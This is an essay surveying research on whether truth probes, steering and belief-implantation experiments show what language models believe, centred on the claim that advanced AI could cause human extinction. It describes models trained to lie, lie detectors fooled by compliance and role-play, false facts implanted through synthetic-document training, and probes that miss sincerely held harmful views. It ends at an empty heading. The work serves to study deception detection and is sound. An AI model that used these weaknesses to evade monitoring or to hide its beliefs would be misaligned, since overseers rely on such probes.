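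A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did well on plain Spanish translations, where truth and the log-probability of the statement correlate at 0.95. It did worse than chance on several other datasets, and negated statements show why. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama 2 model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, so the likely sentence is false. The correlation is −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations. Probes trained on true and false statements carried over much better, so they must detect something besides likelihood.

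The steering results separate truth from likelihood less clearly. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along each direction while the model judged translations. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the likelihood direction scored 0.70, compared with 0.85 for a direction derived from plain and negated statements about cities. For the reverse effect, making the model call true statements false, the scores were 0.54 and 0.97. Marks and Tegmark suspect that the high correlation between truth and likelihood in translations contributed, but they list the result among their unanswered questions.

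### A common warning and an unusual paraphrase

"Advanced AI could cause human extinction" and "Advanced AI could render humankind extinct" mean the same thing, so their truth scores should match. A probe that tracks how likely the wording is can still score them very differently.

Suppose that, after "Advanced AI", a model assigns the invented probabilities below to the remaining words. L is the average of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, which makes sentences of different lengths comparable. Suppose also that the probe has learned to compute a score of 2L + 4, and that the researcher reads the logistic function of this score as the probability that the sentence is true.

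| Sentence | Probabilities after "Advanced AI" | L | Score | "Truth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could cause human extinction. | 0.2, 0.1, 0.25, 0.8 | −1.38 | 1.24 | 0.78 |
| Advanced AI could render humankind extinct. | 0.2, 0.01, 0.01, 0.5 | −2.88 | −1.76 | 0.15 |
| Advanced AI could not cause human extinction. | 0.2, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.8 | −1.70 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The warning comes out as probably true and its paraphrase as probably false. The denial also comes out as probably true, because it uses the same familiar words as the warning. A researcher who tested only the warning would see 0.78 and have no reason to suspect a problem.

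Likelihood is at least easy to measure, because the model's outputs give L for any sentence. The researcher can write a dozen versions of the claim, from clichéd to strange, and see whether the truth score rises and falls with L. She can also train the probe on settled statements whose truth doesn't match their likelihood, such as rarely stated truths ("The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'") and popular falsehoods ("People use only 10% of their brains").

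Wording can have a large effect on real models. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements by adding typos, rearranging them to sound like the film character Yoda, or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual the altered statements were using *perplexity*, which is e^(−L). In the example, perplexity is about 4 for the common warning and 18 for the paraphrase. With Llama 3.1 8B, probes separated simple true and false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but this fell as perplexity rose. AUROC fell at similar rates for most of the ten models they tested.

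Haller and colleagues still found a decline when they trained new probes on the altered statements, so the activations themselves separated true from false less well. A low truth score for a strange paraphrase could therefore mean that the probe tracks likelihood, or that the model hasn't determined whether the sentence is true. Perplexity doesn't fully explain the decline, since translation made the separation much worse without making the text measurably less likely.

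They did not test natural paraphrases, which are hard to produce automatically without changing the meaning. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) did, in five models given extra training on wrong answers. A direction for honesty had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording, but between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions, even when only individual words had changed. Truth directions from ordinary models may well be less sensitive to rewording. But testing on the original wording did not reveal the problem, and many danger probes would be tested only that way.

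### When the truth is also the required answer

Compliance is harder to measure than likelihood, and in some training sets it is impossible to separate from truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a small game. The prompt gives a model the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1. The model should report the real value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival.

With allies, the true value and the required answer are the same in every round, so training a probe on those rounds to detect the truth produces the same weights as training it to detect the required answer. With rivals, the true value and the required answer are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1.

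Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to play the game until it lied to rivals every time. Probes trained on allies then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on rivals, which means 0.994 for the required answer. The activations still contained information about the truth, since probes trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same activations. The 0.006 alone could be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth internally.

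The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, and the flag's value appears in the prompt, so these probes may have read a copy of it that the model retained. Training only on allies also doesn't always produce the wrong reading. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the flag's value, probes trained only on allies still ranked most true values correctly, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Only a case where the truth and the required answer differ can show what a probe trained on allies measures.

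### Fifteen characters who deny the facts

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, constructed many such cases. They wanted to know whether existing probes follow a model's *default belief*, which is the position that the ordinary assistant states consistently when it has no incentive to say otherwise. To establish it, they asked each question five times under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and discarded questions on which the answers were factually wrong.

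They then gave the models 15 characters to play who reject basic facts. Five exist in the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer, five are fictional, including a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. The prompts describe the character but don't say how to answer. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as the assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses. A language model filtered the responses, and the first author checked those that remained by hand.

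If each response is paired with the prompt that produced it, every true response follows the assistant's prompt and every false one follows a character's. A probe could then get a perfect score just by recognising the prompt. Tracking likelihood would also help the probe, because the true response was more likely in 83% of pairs.

Von Klinski and colleagues therefore added a condition called *shared-persona prefill*. They put both responses after the character's prompt, as though the model had written each in that role. The conspiracy theorist says in one response that the Moon landing was real and in the other that the government filmed it in Hollywood. The prompt no longer reveals which response is true. The true response is now the unlikely one, and it also goes against the instruction to be a conspiracy theorist.

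Since this condition changes several things at once, they also built three smaller tests, each of which sets truth against one property.

| Truth runs against | Set-up | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A game gives points only for wrong answers, and nearly all earlier answers were wrong. Is 11 a prime number? | Yes | No |
| Persona belief | Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the reply may agree or disagree with her. What is 7 × 6? | 42 | 13 |
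| Compliance | The answer must be in square brackets. What is 7 + 6? | (13) | [11] |

They tested eight probes from earlier work on all of this, along with a chat-adapted version of one of them and a new probe of their own. The table gives the AUROCs for six of these on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Shared prefill | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
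| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts recited under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| About 130,000 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
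| The new training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The third row shows a probe called Goldowsky-Dill RepE, named after its source's lead author. Its training data pair the same scientific facts with an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The instruction alone determines the label, so the probe could fit the data without learning anything about truth. It scores fairly well when the prompts differ, but slightly below chance when they don't.

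All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on compliance, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39. The exception reached 0.956 on compliance but ranked every pair in the wrong order on persona belief.

The most surprising figure is the 0.070 in the first row. That probe was trained on bare statements about cities and Spanish words, with no instructions to obey or break, so it cannot have learned compliance from its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that assistant training links dishonesty with rule-breaking inside the model. A more modest explanation is that the direction tracks incorrectness in a broad sense that includes putting an answer in the wrong brackets. Under either explanation, something other than factual truth affected the score.

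The pattern also varies between models. The probe from the fifth row scored 0.989 on compliance on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4. A researcher therefore can't assume that a probe that passes these tests on one model will pass them on another.

### Training truth against obedience

The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression, distinguished mainly by its training data. A third of the examples are plain statements, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", presented as the model's reply to a request to state a fact. Another third are negated statements. In the rest, the prompt instructs the model to answer wrongly, as in "No matter the question, always answer with No", followed by "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" Von Klinski and colleagues supply both "Yes" and "No" as answers and label "Yes" as the honest one.

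A probe that tracked compliance would classify the first two thirds of the examples correctly and get every example in the last third wrong. A probe that tracked likelihood would also fail on the last third, because the models gave the wrong answer more than 99% of the combined probability of the two answers. Of the three properties, only truth sorts all the examples correctly.

As von Klinski and colleagues say, it is not very surprising that the probe then passes tests for the same two confounders. The 0.976 under shared-persona prefill is better evidence, since the training data contain no flat-earthers or wizards. But the forced wrong answers account for only part of that score. Reading the activation at the marker that ends the model's turn, instead of at the statement's last token, raised the plain-statement probe's score from 0.607 to 0.898 with the same training statements. Adding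 the forced wrong answers to the chat version raised its score from 0.885 to 0.975. They seem to have mattered much more on Gemma 4, where the chat version scored 0.215 under prefill and the new probe scored 0.988.

Von Klinski and colleagues expect that many more confounders remain, and one of their results is hard to explain without them. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but only 0.171 under shared-persona prefill. Prefilling the responses is probably not the cause, because the same probe scored 0.991 on Llama when they placed both responses after the *assistant's* prompt. Some other property of the role-play must have reversed the probe, and nobody has identified it yet. The new probe has weaknesses too, scoring only 0.693 for the British wizard on Gemma 3.

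### Popular answers in many wordings

A probe might also track how likely the model is to give an answer, in any wording. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an *answer basin* as all the continuations of a question that give the same answer, and its *mass* as their total probability. "Yes, it could cause human extinction" and "Yes, it could render humankind extinct" belong to the same basin. The paper proposes that directions which seem to represent correctness, safety or social bias in fact follow the mass of the answers. A probe that tracked mass perfectly would pass the paraphrase test, because a rare wording of a likely answer still belongs to a basin with high mass.

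They tested the idea on four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, mostly with multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, they trained two sets of probes to prefer correct answers. They trained the first set on questions where the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one, and the second on questions where a wrong answer had the higher probability. When they tested both sets on the same new questions, the first chose correct answers more often than a simple baseline and the second less often, for all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

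In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained the probes only on pairs of *wrong* answers to science questions, with the answer of greater mass as the target. The probes then chose the correct answer to 70% to 83% of new questions, depending on the model. Choosing the answer with the most probable wording was right only 50% to 65% of the time. A probe can therefore look like a detector of correct answers without any training on correctness, as long as the model usually favours the correct answer.

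Steering followed the same pattern in the one model tested. A vector built to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer the model already gave more probability, even when that answer was wrong. If a model already leans toward "yes" on whether AI could cause human extinction, steering it along a supposed truth direction might only strengthen that leaning.

A model that assigns most of the probability to a wrong answer may well represent that answer as true, and training a probe to score it low would then reverse a real truth direction. Hofweber and colleagues also measure credence by adding up the probability of every way of saying "yes", so on their account this probability is close to the model's degree of belief, provided that the model isn't lying. Probability becomes an unreliable measure of belief when something else shifts it, such as an order to answer "No".

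In von Klinski and colleagues' likelihood test, the wrong answer was always more probable, but their probe still ranked the right answers first. At least one linear direction therefore tracks something other than the probability the model currently assigns to an answer. It might track truth as the model represents it, or it might track the probability the answer would have had without the test's misleading prompt.

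### What an assistant is supposed to say about AI

That last possibility matters most for AI danger. Developers generally want assistants to give measured answers on disputed subjects such as the future of AI. A measured answer grants that advanced AI could cause human extinction but doesn't say that it will. A probe that tracked the expected answer would therefore score the "could" statement high and the "will" statement low. A probe that tracked truth should produce the same pattern if the model represented the risk as 10%. Comparing the two scores therefore does little to distinguish truth from compliance, though it does help distinguish truth from stance.

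Likelihood could push the scores in another direction. A probe sensitive to familiar phrases might give a high score to a bold warning even while the assistant politely declines to agree with it, and the gap would look like a hidden belief. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) acknowledge a similar problem in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, where their truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

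A researcher can use the method of forced wrong answers on claims about AI danger. She instructs the model to answer every question about AI with "No", then has the probe score both "Yes" and "No" as answers to "Could advanced AI cause human extinction?" She compares these scores with those under a neutral prompt. If the instruction reverses which answer scores higher, the probe's scores probably reflect compliance with the prompt. If the same answer scores higher under both prompts, she has ruled out simple compliance with that instruction as the explanation.

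But assistant training works like an instruction that no prompt removes, and the published tests cannot separate its effects from truth. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the default assistant answered correctly, so in their data the true answer always matches the assistant's usual answer, much as it does with Jayabahu's allies. Nobody knows whether the two match on the extinction claim. The researcher could also run the probe on the pretrained model to see how far assistant training moved the score. Even a large shift would be ambiguous, because the training may have changed what the model represents as true as well as what it has learned to say.

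## Whether the representation is used as a belief would be

Suppose a researcher has a direction that tracks what the model represents as true, and it scores the extinction claim as true. Premise 4 adds that the model uses this representation as a believer uses a belief. A person who believes that advanced AI could cause human extinction draws on that belief when she estimates other things, gives advice or hears someone deny it. In a model, the representation could be present in the activations without affecting the model's estimates, its advice or its response to a denial.

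### Information that the model does not use

Each layer adds to the running total in the activation, and later layers don't have to erase what earlier ones added. Information that helped the model with one token can therefore remain after it has stopped being useful, and a probe will still find it.

Take activations of two numbers again, h = (h₁, h₂), and suppose that the later layers choose between "Yes" and "No" by the rule

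logit(Yes) − logit(No) = 2h₁

Suppose also that an earlier layer sets h₂ to 1 if it classifies the statement as true and to −1 if it classifies it as false. A probe with w = (0, 1) recovers this classification without error, but changing h₂ from 1 to −1 does not change the answer.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a similar gap in language models, whose activations encode the direction of cause and effect even when their yes-or-no answers don't express it. When an intervention has no effect, however, the probe may be at fault. *The kinematics of factual commitment in Llama 3.1 8B*, an informal forum post, reports adding two vectors to a model's activations to try to correct its wrong answers. This changed the model's phrasing, with openings such as "While many people think that", but not the facts it stated. The post also reports that the probe had mostly learned which dataset a question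 came from, so the intervention may not have acted on a representation of truth at all.

### Adding a direction and taking it away

Steering can help show whether a model uses a direction, but any large enough push can disturb a model, so researchers need to compare the result with pushes of the same size in random directions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for a direction that separates correct from incorrect statements. Steering along it changed error rates by 10.9 percentage points, while steering along random directions had no effect.

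Steering tests whether a direction *can* change the answer. Removing the direction tests whether the model needs it. The simplest removal subtracts the part of the activation that lies along w:

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

In the miniature example, "Advanced AI could cause human extinction" had h = (4, 1), and the danger direction was w = (3, 1). So w·h = 13, w·w = 10, and removing the direction gives h′ = (4, 1) − 1.3 × (3, 1) = (0.1, −0.3). Now w·h′ is 0, as intended. But the probe's constant was −9, so the sentence scores −9, the same as "People will always be able to switch AI off", the most reassuring sentence in the table. The removal therefore pushes the sentence strongly toward reassurance. Subtracting only 0.4w would make it neutral, because that moves it to (2.8, 0.6), which scores 0.

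If the answers stay the same even after the representation is carefully removed, the model may have the same information elsewhere. Cho and colleagues found that the signal for correctness occupied between three and eight dimensions, so deleting one direction could leave much of that signal in place.

### What a steered statement proves

If adding a direction makes a model say that AI is dangerous, and adding random directions does not, then the direction can cause the statement. This doesn't show that the model believes it, because an instruction to say that AI is dangerous would also cause the statement, and nobody would take that answer as evidence of belief. The direction may carry much the same content as the instruction, especially if the researcher built it from instructions to play a role, as Braun did for some directions.

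The table gives the effects one might expect from four different directions. These are predictions, not results.

| What the direction adds | "Is advanced AI dangerous?" | "Is advanced AI safe?" | Budget advised for an off-switch | A soup recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preference for "Yes" | Yes | Yes | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| An alarmed tone | Yes | No | Probably higher | Full of warnings |
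| An order to call AI dangerous | Yes | No | Unchanged, if the model obeys to the letter | Unchanged |
| The claim, represented as true | Yes | No | Higher | Unchanged |

All four directions produce the same answer to the first question, and the steering studies of the AI-danger dataset relied on questions of this kind. The order and the represented claim differ only in the budget, which the researcher never asked the model to change. Evidence of belief has to come from inferences and choices like this one, which nobody trained or requested.

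*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examines whether models retract their own wrong answers. They rarely did, even when they had the knowledge to recognize the mistake. Probes tended to label an answer correct if the model kept it and incorrect if the model retracted it, even when the label was wrong. Steering along the belief direction changed whether the model retracted. The effect therefore extended beyond judging a statement to deciding whether to take back an earlier answer, though these tasks are fairly similar.

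Steering also does not show whose belief has changed. Capable models told that "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red" answer blue when asked about Anna's belief and red when asked about reality. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found that one part of the activation holds the colour, both for Anna's belief and for reality, while another selects which of the two the question is about. In three models, they identified the part that holds the colour using characters' beliefs, then swapped its contents when the model was asked about reality. This moved the answer 87% to 95% of the way to the other colour. By analogy, a researcher could find a direction entirely from what characters think about AI, steer with it, and change what the model says about the actual danger.

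### Two answers competing during reasoning

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tracked rival answers while a model was still reasoning. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions preceded by a false claim, such as "George Auriol worked in London. Where did George Auriol work?" The models answered such questions correctly (here, Paris) without the claim.

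1. Let the model reason in writing and record its activations at each step.
2. Copy each activation into a second run of the same model, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x".
3. Let the second run continue, and note whether it mentions Paris or London.
4. Subtract the share of activations that yield London from the share that yield Paris, leaving out steps that never yield either.

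A result of 1 would mean that only Paris appeared, and −1 that only London did. Gemma's median was 0.45 without a false claim and −0.35 with one. When the prompt mentioned the wrong answer in passing, as in "Ankara is a city" before a question about the capital of Afghanistan, the median was still 0.34. So most of the drop came from the false claim, and only a little from mentioning the wrong answer. Llama's median fell less with the false claim, from 0.61 to 0.21.

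For the causal test, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took an activation that yielded the answer the model had *not* chosen and added it at every tenth step of the reasoning, stopping before the final answer. They did the same with sentences containing an ambiguous pronoun. The gap between the two answers' logits moved in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer they were promoting. Chance would give 50%.

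This test counts any shift as a success, however small, so the model may well have given the same answer as before even in successful cases. The paper reports no comparison with random vectors. An activation that makes a second run talk about London will probably also make the word "London" more likely in the first run, whatever the model believes. The experiment is fair evidence that what researchers decode during reasoning affects the answer. It did not test whether a model pushed toward London would then infer that Auriol was paid in pounds.

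### All four conditions in one study

Use is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, presented at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They trained controlled linear probes on two kinds of activation: the running total after a layer and the output of single attention heads, which are the parallel units that make up an attention block.

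| Condition | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes for truth | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes applied across datasets | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Training on diverse data | Truth directions consistent across subjects |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions | Reliable changes in later behaviour |

The results were especially encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which roughly requires a state to play a basic version of belief's causal role.

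This is the best evidence that models have something belief-like, but it concerns truth in general rather than AI danger. The result was weaker for coherence, the condition best suited to contested claims like the one about extinction. Uniformity came from training on diverse data, so that result doesn't carry over to a direction found only on statements about cities. Diverse factual data can also share a confounder, such as the compliance that misled most of von Klinski and colleagues' probes. The "reliable changes in later behaviour" partly satisfy the use condition, but how much evidence of belief they provide depends on how far they extend beyond the steered statement.

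### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can also give a model a false belief on purpose and measure how deep it goes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared three methods. The first was a system prompt asserting the fact, the most effective of 20 that another model had written. The second edited the model's weights directly. The third, *synthetic document finetuning*, trained the model on 40,000 generated news articles, textbook pages and similar documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

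They defined the depth of a belief by three properties:

- **Generality.** A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that figure in code for a smart oven, in safety rules for a bakery, and in an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining their ovens.
- **Robustness.** The belief should survive when researchers tell the model that its training included something false and that it should reason from first principles. It should also survive a request to find errors in a text that assumes the fact, and a four-turn debate with another model that argues against it.
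- **Internal representation.** The activations should resemble those for facts the model learned normally.

Direct editing did poorly throughout. Training on documents did well on all three properties, except where the fact contradicted something basic.

| Kind of false fact | Example | After training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held; activations indistinguishable from those for true facts |
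| Earlier event | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held; indistinguishable in three of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held; distinguishable |
| Glaring error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Brittle under scrutiny; distinguishable |

"Indistinguishable" refers to a demanding test in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and searched for any direction that separated false from true across subjects. Even a successful probe might have detected something other than disbelief, because the generated documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one probe relied partly on features for how normal a text seemed.

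Longer reasoning didn't weaken the implanted beliefs much. Qwen3 32B kept to its implanted facts through as many as 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and in one case it noted that 350°F is the usual advice but still chose 450°F. The model was less consistent about gravity. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Using a claim in one task, even a demanding one, is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on the claim everywhere.

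The prompted models are the most instructive for claims about AI danger. They applied the false fact in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from it, much as a believer would. A truth probe trained on general knowledge also tended to score the false fact as true and the real one as false. But the prompted models often abandoned the false fact when challenged. A researcher who prompted a model with the extinction claim and ran only the first two tests could therefore mistake the model's acceptance of the claim for belief.

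Slocum and colleagues note that they implanted isolated facts, whereas many uses in AI safety would need whole systems of connected beliefs or beliefs about values. The extinction claim is connected to many other beliefs, including how fast AI is improving, how well developers can control it and what governments will do. But nothing in a model's training data refutes the claim, so it is probably more like the news about Indonesia than the law of gravity, and training might instil it fairly easily.

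### Facts supplied in the prompt

Training can make a model's use of a prompted fact less shallow. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on documents that each followed a labelled slot in the prompt, which stated the fact that the document took for granted. They wanted the model to treat anything in the slot as its own knowledge. On simple questions, the original model acted on a new false fact without citing the prompt as the source 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

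The beliefs were weaker when a user pushed back. The user first asked whether the model was sure and said that reliable sources disagreed, then claimed to have checked authoritative references and told the model to correct itself. The model stuck to facts from the slot more often than to facts in an ordinary prompt, but less often than to facts that researchers had implanted individually.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source. They warn that although the scores improved, this is training on the test, because the model may have learned only to stop citing the prompt. The warning also applies to commercial assistants. If a developer has rewarded certain answers to questions about AI risk, the model's answers to those questions are no longer much evidence of what it believes, and a researcher will learn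 more from questions the developer didn't think of.

Because behaviour had become hard to trust, they also looked inside the model with a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations from the middle of the model into the words they make more likely. They counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", which appeared often when the original model processed a response asserting a false fact. In the trained model, these words were about as rare as when it recalled a true fact. This suggests that the trained model wasn't silently rejecting the false fact, although a model can fail to reject a claim without believing it. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues more generally that detectors that look for conflict between what a model says and what it believes can miss a model that sincerely holds a harmful view.

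For facts about the model's own situation, Sutradhar and Roger measured only behaviour. They decline to claim that the model believes these facts, because it might just be going along with what it was told. "Advanced AI could cause human extinction" is close to being a fact about the model's own situation when the model reading it is an advanced AI.

### Uses that would count for a claim about AI danger

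These experiments used facts from fields such as cookery, physics and sport. At least four kinds of use would be comparable evidence for a claim about AI danger.

**Estimates that cohere across questions.** A researcher can ask in separate conversations for the chance that someone builds AI more capable than humans this century, the chance that humans then lose control of it, and the chance that they then die out. If the model answers 80%, 25% and 50%, its estimate for extinction by this route should be 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 10%. She can also ask about a less direct consequence, such as the chance that a child born in 2026 will be alive in 2100. Suppose that ordinary mortality figures put this at 80%. An independent 10% chance of human extinction before then should lower it to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. A model that still answers 80% has left out the risk it estimated elsewhere. Many people who worry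 about AI also pay into a pension without adjusting for that risk, so this failure would be evidence against belief but would not rule it out.

The estimate should also stay the same when the model gets no new evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* asked models the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while showing them their earlier answers. A model's own answers aren't new evidence, so its probabilities shouldn't change on average, but they drifted early in the sequence.

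**Advice that weighs the risk.** Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of options with graded attributes. They compared the attribute a model said had mattered most with the one that explained its choices. A researcher could do the same with pairs of plans for releasing an AI system, A and B, and fit

Pr(choose A) = σ(β₁·Δcost + β₂·Δdelay + β₃·Δcontrol)

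where each Δ is the difference between the plans and "control" grades how easily engineers can switch the system off. The ratio −β₃/β₂ is the extra delay the model would accept for one more grade of control. If β₃ is close to zero, the model's talk of extinction isn't affecting its advice. The plans should describe the off-switch and leave out the word "risk", so that the model has to supply the danger itself. A prompt that states the danger would let the model give cautious advice without relying on any view of its own.

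A model that believes a claim shouldn't abandon it when a user just says "No, that's wrong", which is hardly evidence. But models give way on many subjects. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* looked for commitments so basic that almost no argument could dislodge them, and found that most models failed to maintain them reliably. A researcher therefore needs a baseline. If a model abandons the extinction claim after two rebuttals and the boiling point of water after three, it is easily swayed in general, and giving up the extinction claim shows little about how it holds that claim in particular.

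Real evidence should raise or lower a model's estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction. Suppose the model starts at 10% and reads a result that is three times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and the estimate to 25%. A reassuring result that is half as likely if AI will cause extinction should lower the original 10% to about 5%. We can't expect a model to match these figures exactly. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* found that some ways of giving a model evidence produced nearly perfect updates, while others produced a learned rule of thumb that often worked better on the actual task. It matters more that the estimate responds to the content of the evidence, as Sarfati and colleagues found when they removed or inserted news articles.

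The researcher has to test resistance and revision together. A model that never changes its answer passes the resistance test but fails the revision test. A model that agrees with whatever it read last can look responsive to evidence, but it also drops its answer as soon as someone asks "Are you sure?"

### A well-played role

A model could pass all of these tests by playing a role. If a prompt asks it to play a careful pessimist about AI, and it can predict well enough how such a person would respond, it will keep its position when merely contradicted and revise its estimates when given evidence.

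Slocum and colleagues' results with prompted models give a partial answer, since those models drew the right consequences but gave way when challenged. But challenging a model only distinguishes belief from a role that the model drops under pressure. A more capable model might keep up the role through forty turns of debate, so the test should become less informative as models improve.

A dispositionalist might reply that a role with no limits is just a belief. If a model acts as a pessimist would in every conversation, including in choices nobody scripted, calling its pessimism a role may add nothing. This seems right for such a model, but a model that is pessimistic only because of a prompt stops acting that way when the prompt is removed.

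A representationalist can also check whether a model playing a character represents the character's beliefs separately from what the model takes to be true. Steele and colleagues' models kept track of both Anna's belief that the cup was blue and the fact that it was red. A model playing a pessimist about AI might likewise carry two estimates of the danger, say 60% for the pessimist's view and 10% for the actual world. Finding both would show that the model was playing a role. If the researcher found only one estimate, and no prompt explained it, the estimate might still belong to the default assistant, which is also a character.

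## Whose claim is represented: the model, the assistant or a character

Premise 5 is that the state belongs to the model's own standpoint and not to a character's. But "the model" can refer to several things. Suppose a user asks Claude whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, and it answers yes. The view behind the answer might belong to the network, which is the trained weights and the computation they perform in every conversation. It might belong to the default assistant, the persona that Anthropic trained the network to adopt. If an earlier message asked Claude to play the doomsday preacher, the view might belong only to that character. A truth probe returns the same kind of number in all three cases.

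### The network, the assistant and the character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, recommended thinking of a chatbot's behaviour as role-play. This lets people describe the character in everyday terms, such as "believes" or "is lying", without attributing to the network human characteristics it lacks. They applied the idea to chatbots that seem deceptive or self-aware. A chatbot that says "I am afraid of what I might become" would be saying something that fits its character, and the statement alone wouldn't show that anything in the network is afraid.

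Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain how such parts could arise. To predict the next word of a story, a network has to keep track of what the characters want and believe. In their example, Linda asks a former colleague for a job reference without knowing that he wants the job himself. Pretraining therefore teaches the network to simulate a large range of personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They consider it risky to attribute beliefs to the network but reasonable to attribute them to characters in the text it produces, including the Assistant. If they are right, "the model endorses the extinction claim" is best read as a statement about the Assistant.

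They aren't sure how complete this account is, and they describe two extremes. At one extreme, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only because that serves those aims. It could then have a view of AI danger that the Assistant never expresses. At the other, the network is like a simulation engine and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation. The network would then have no view of its own, only the information it needs to work out what its characters would say.

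A character's statement also doesn't show what the author knows. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which someone says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know this is false and want the character to be wrong, or may believe it too. Similarly, the Assistant might say that AI could cause extinction because the network represents the claim as true, or because it represents the Assistant as a character who would say so.

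Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people talk to a *quasi-agent* with *quasi-beliefs*. A system has a quasi-belief if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. Chalmers identifies the quasi-agent as a virtual entity tied to one conversation and its memory, rather than as the abstract model or a piece of hardware. On this view, two people talking to Claude at the same time would be talking to different entities, which could form opposite quasi-beliefs about AI danger.

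Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account focuses on the mechanics of the interaction and avoids the harder problem of conscious experience. The objection matters to anyone asking whether the interlocutor is conscious, but a researcher can leave that question open when studying whether a system relies on the extinction claim.

| Possible owner of the view | How long the view would last |
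|---|---|
| The network | Until someone retrains it |
| The default assistant | Across conversations, unless a prompt or a long exchange displaces it |
| Chalmers's virtual entity | As long as one conversation and its memory |
| A character | As long as the role |

An activation always comes from one token in one conversation, so a single probe reading fits the third row best. A researcher needs readings from many conversations to draw conclusions about the default assistant, and also from many characters to draw conclusions about the network.

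### The dangerous AI as a stock character

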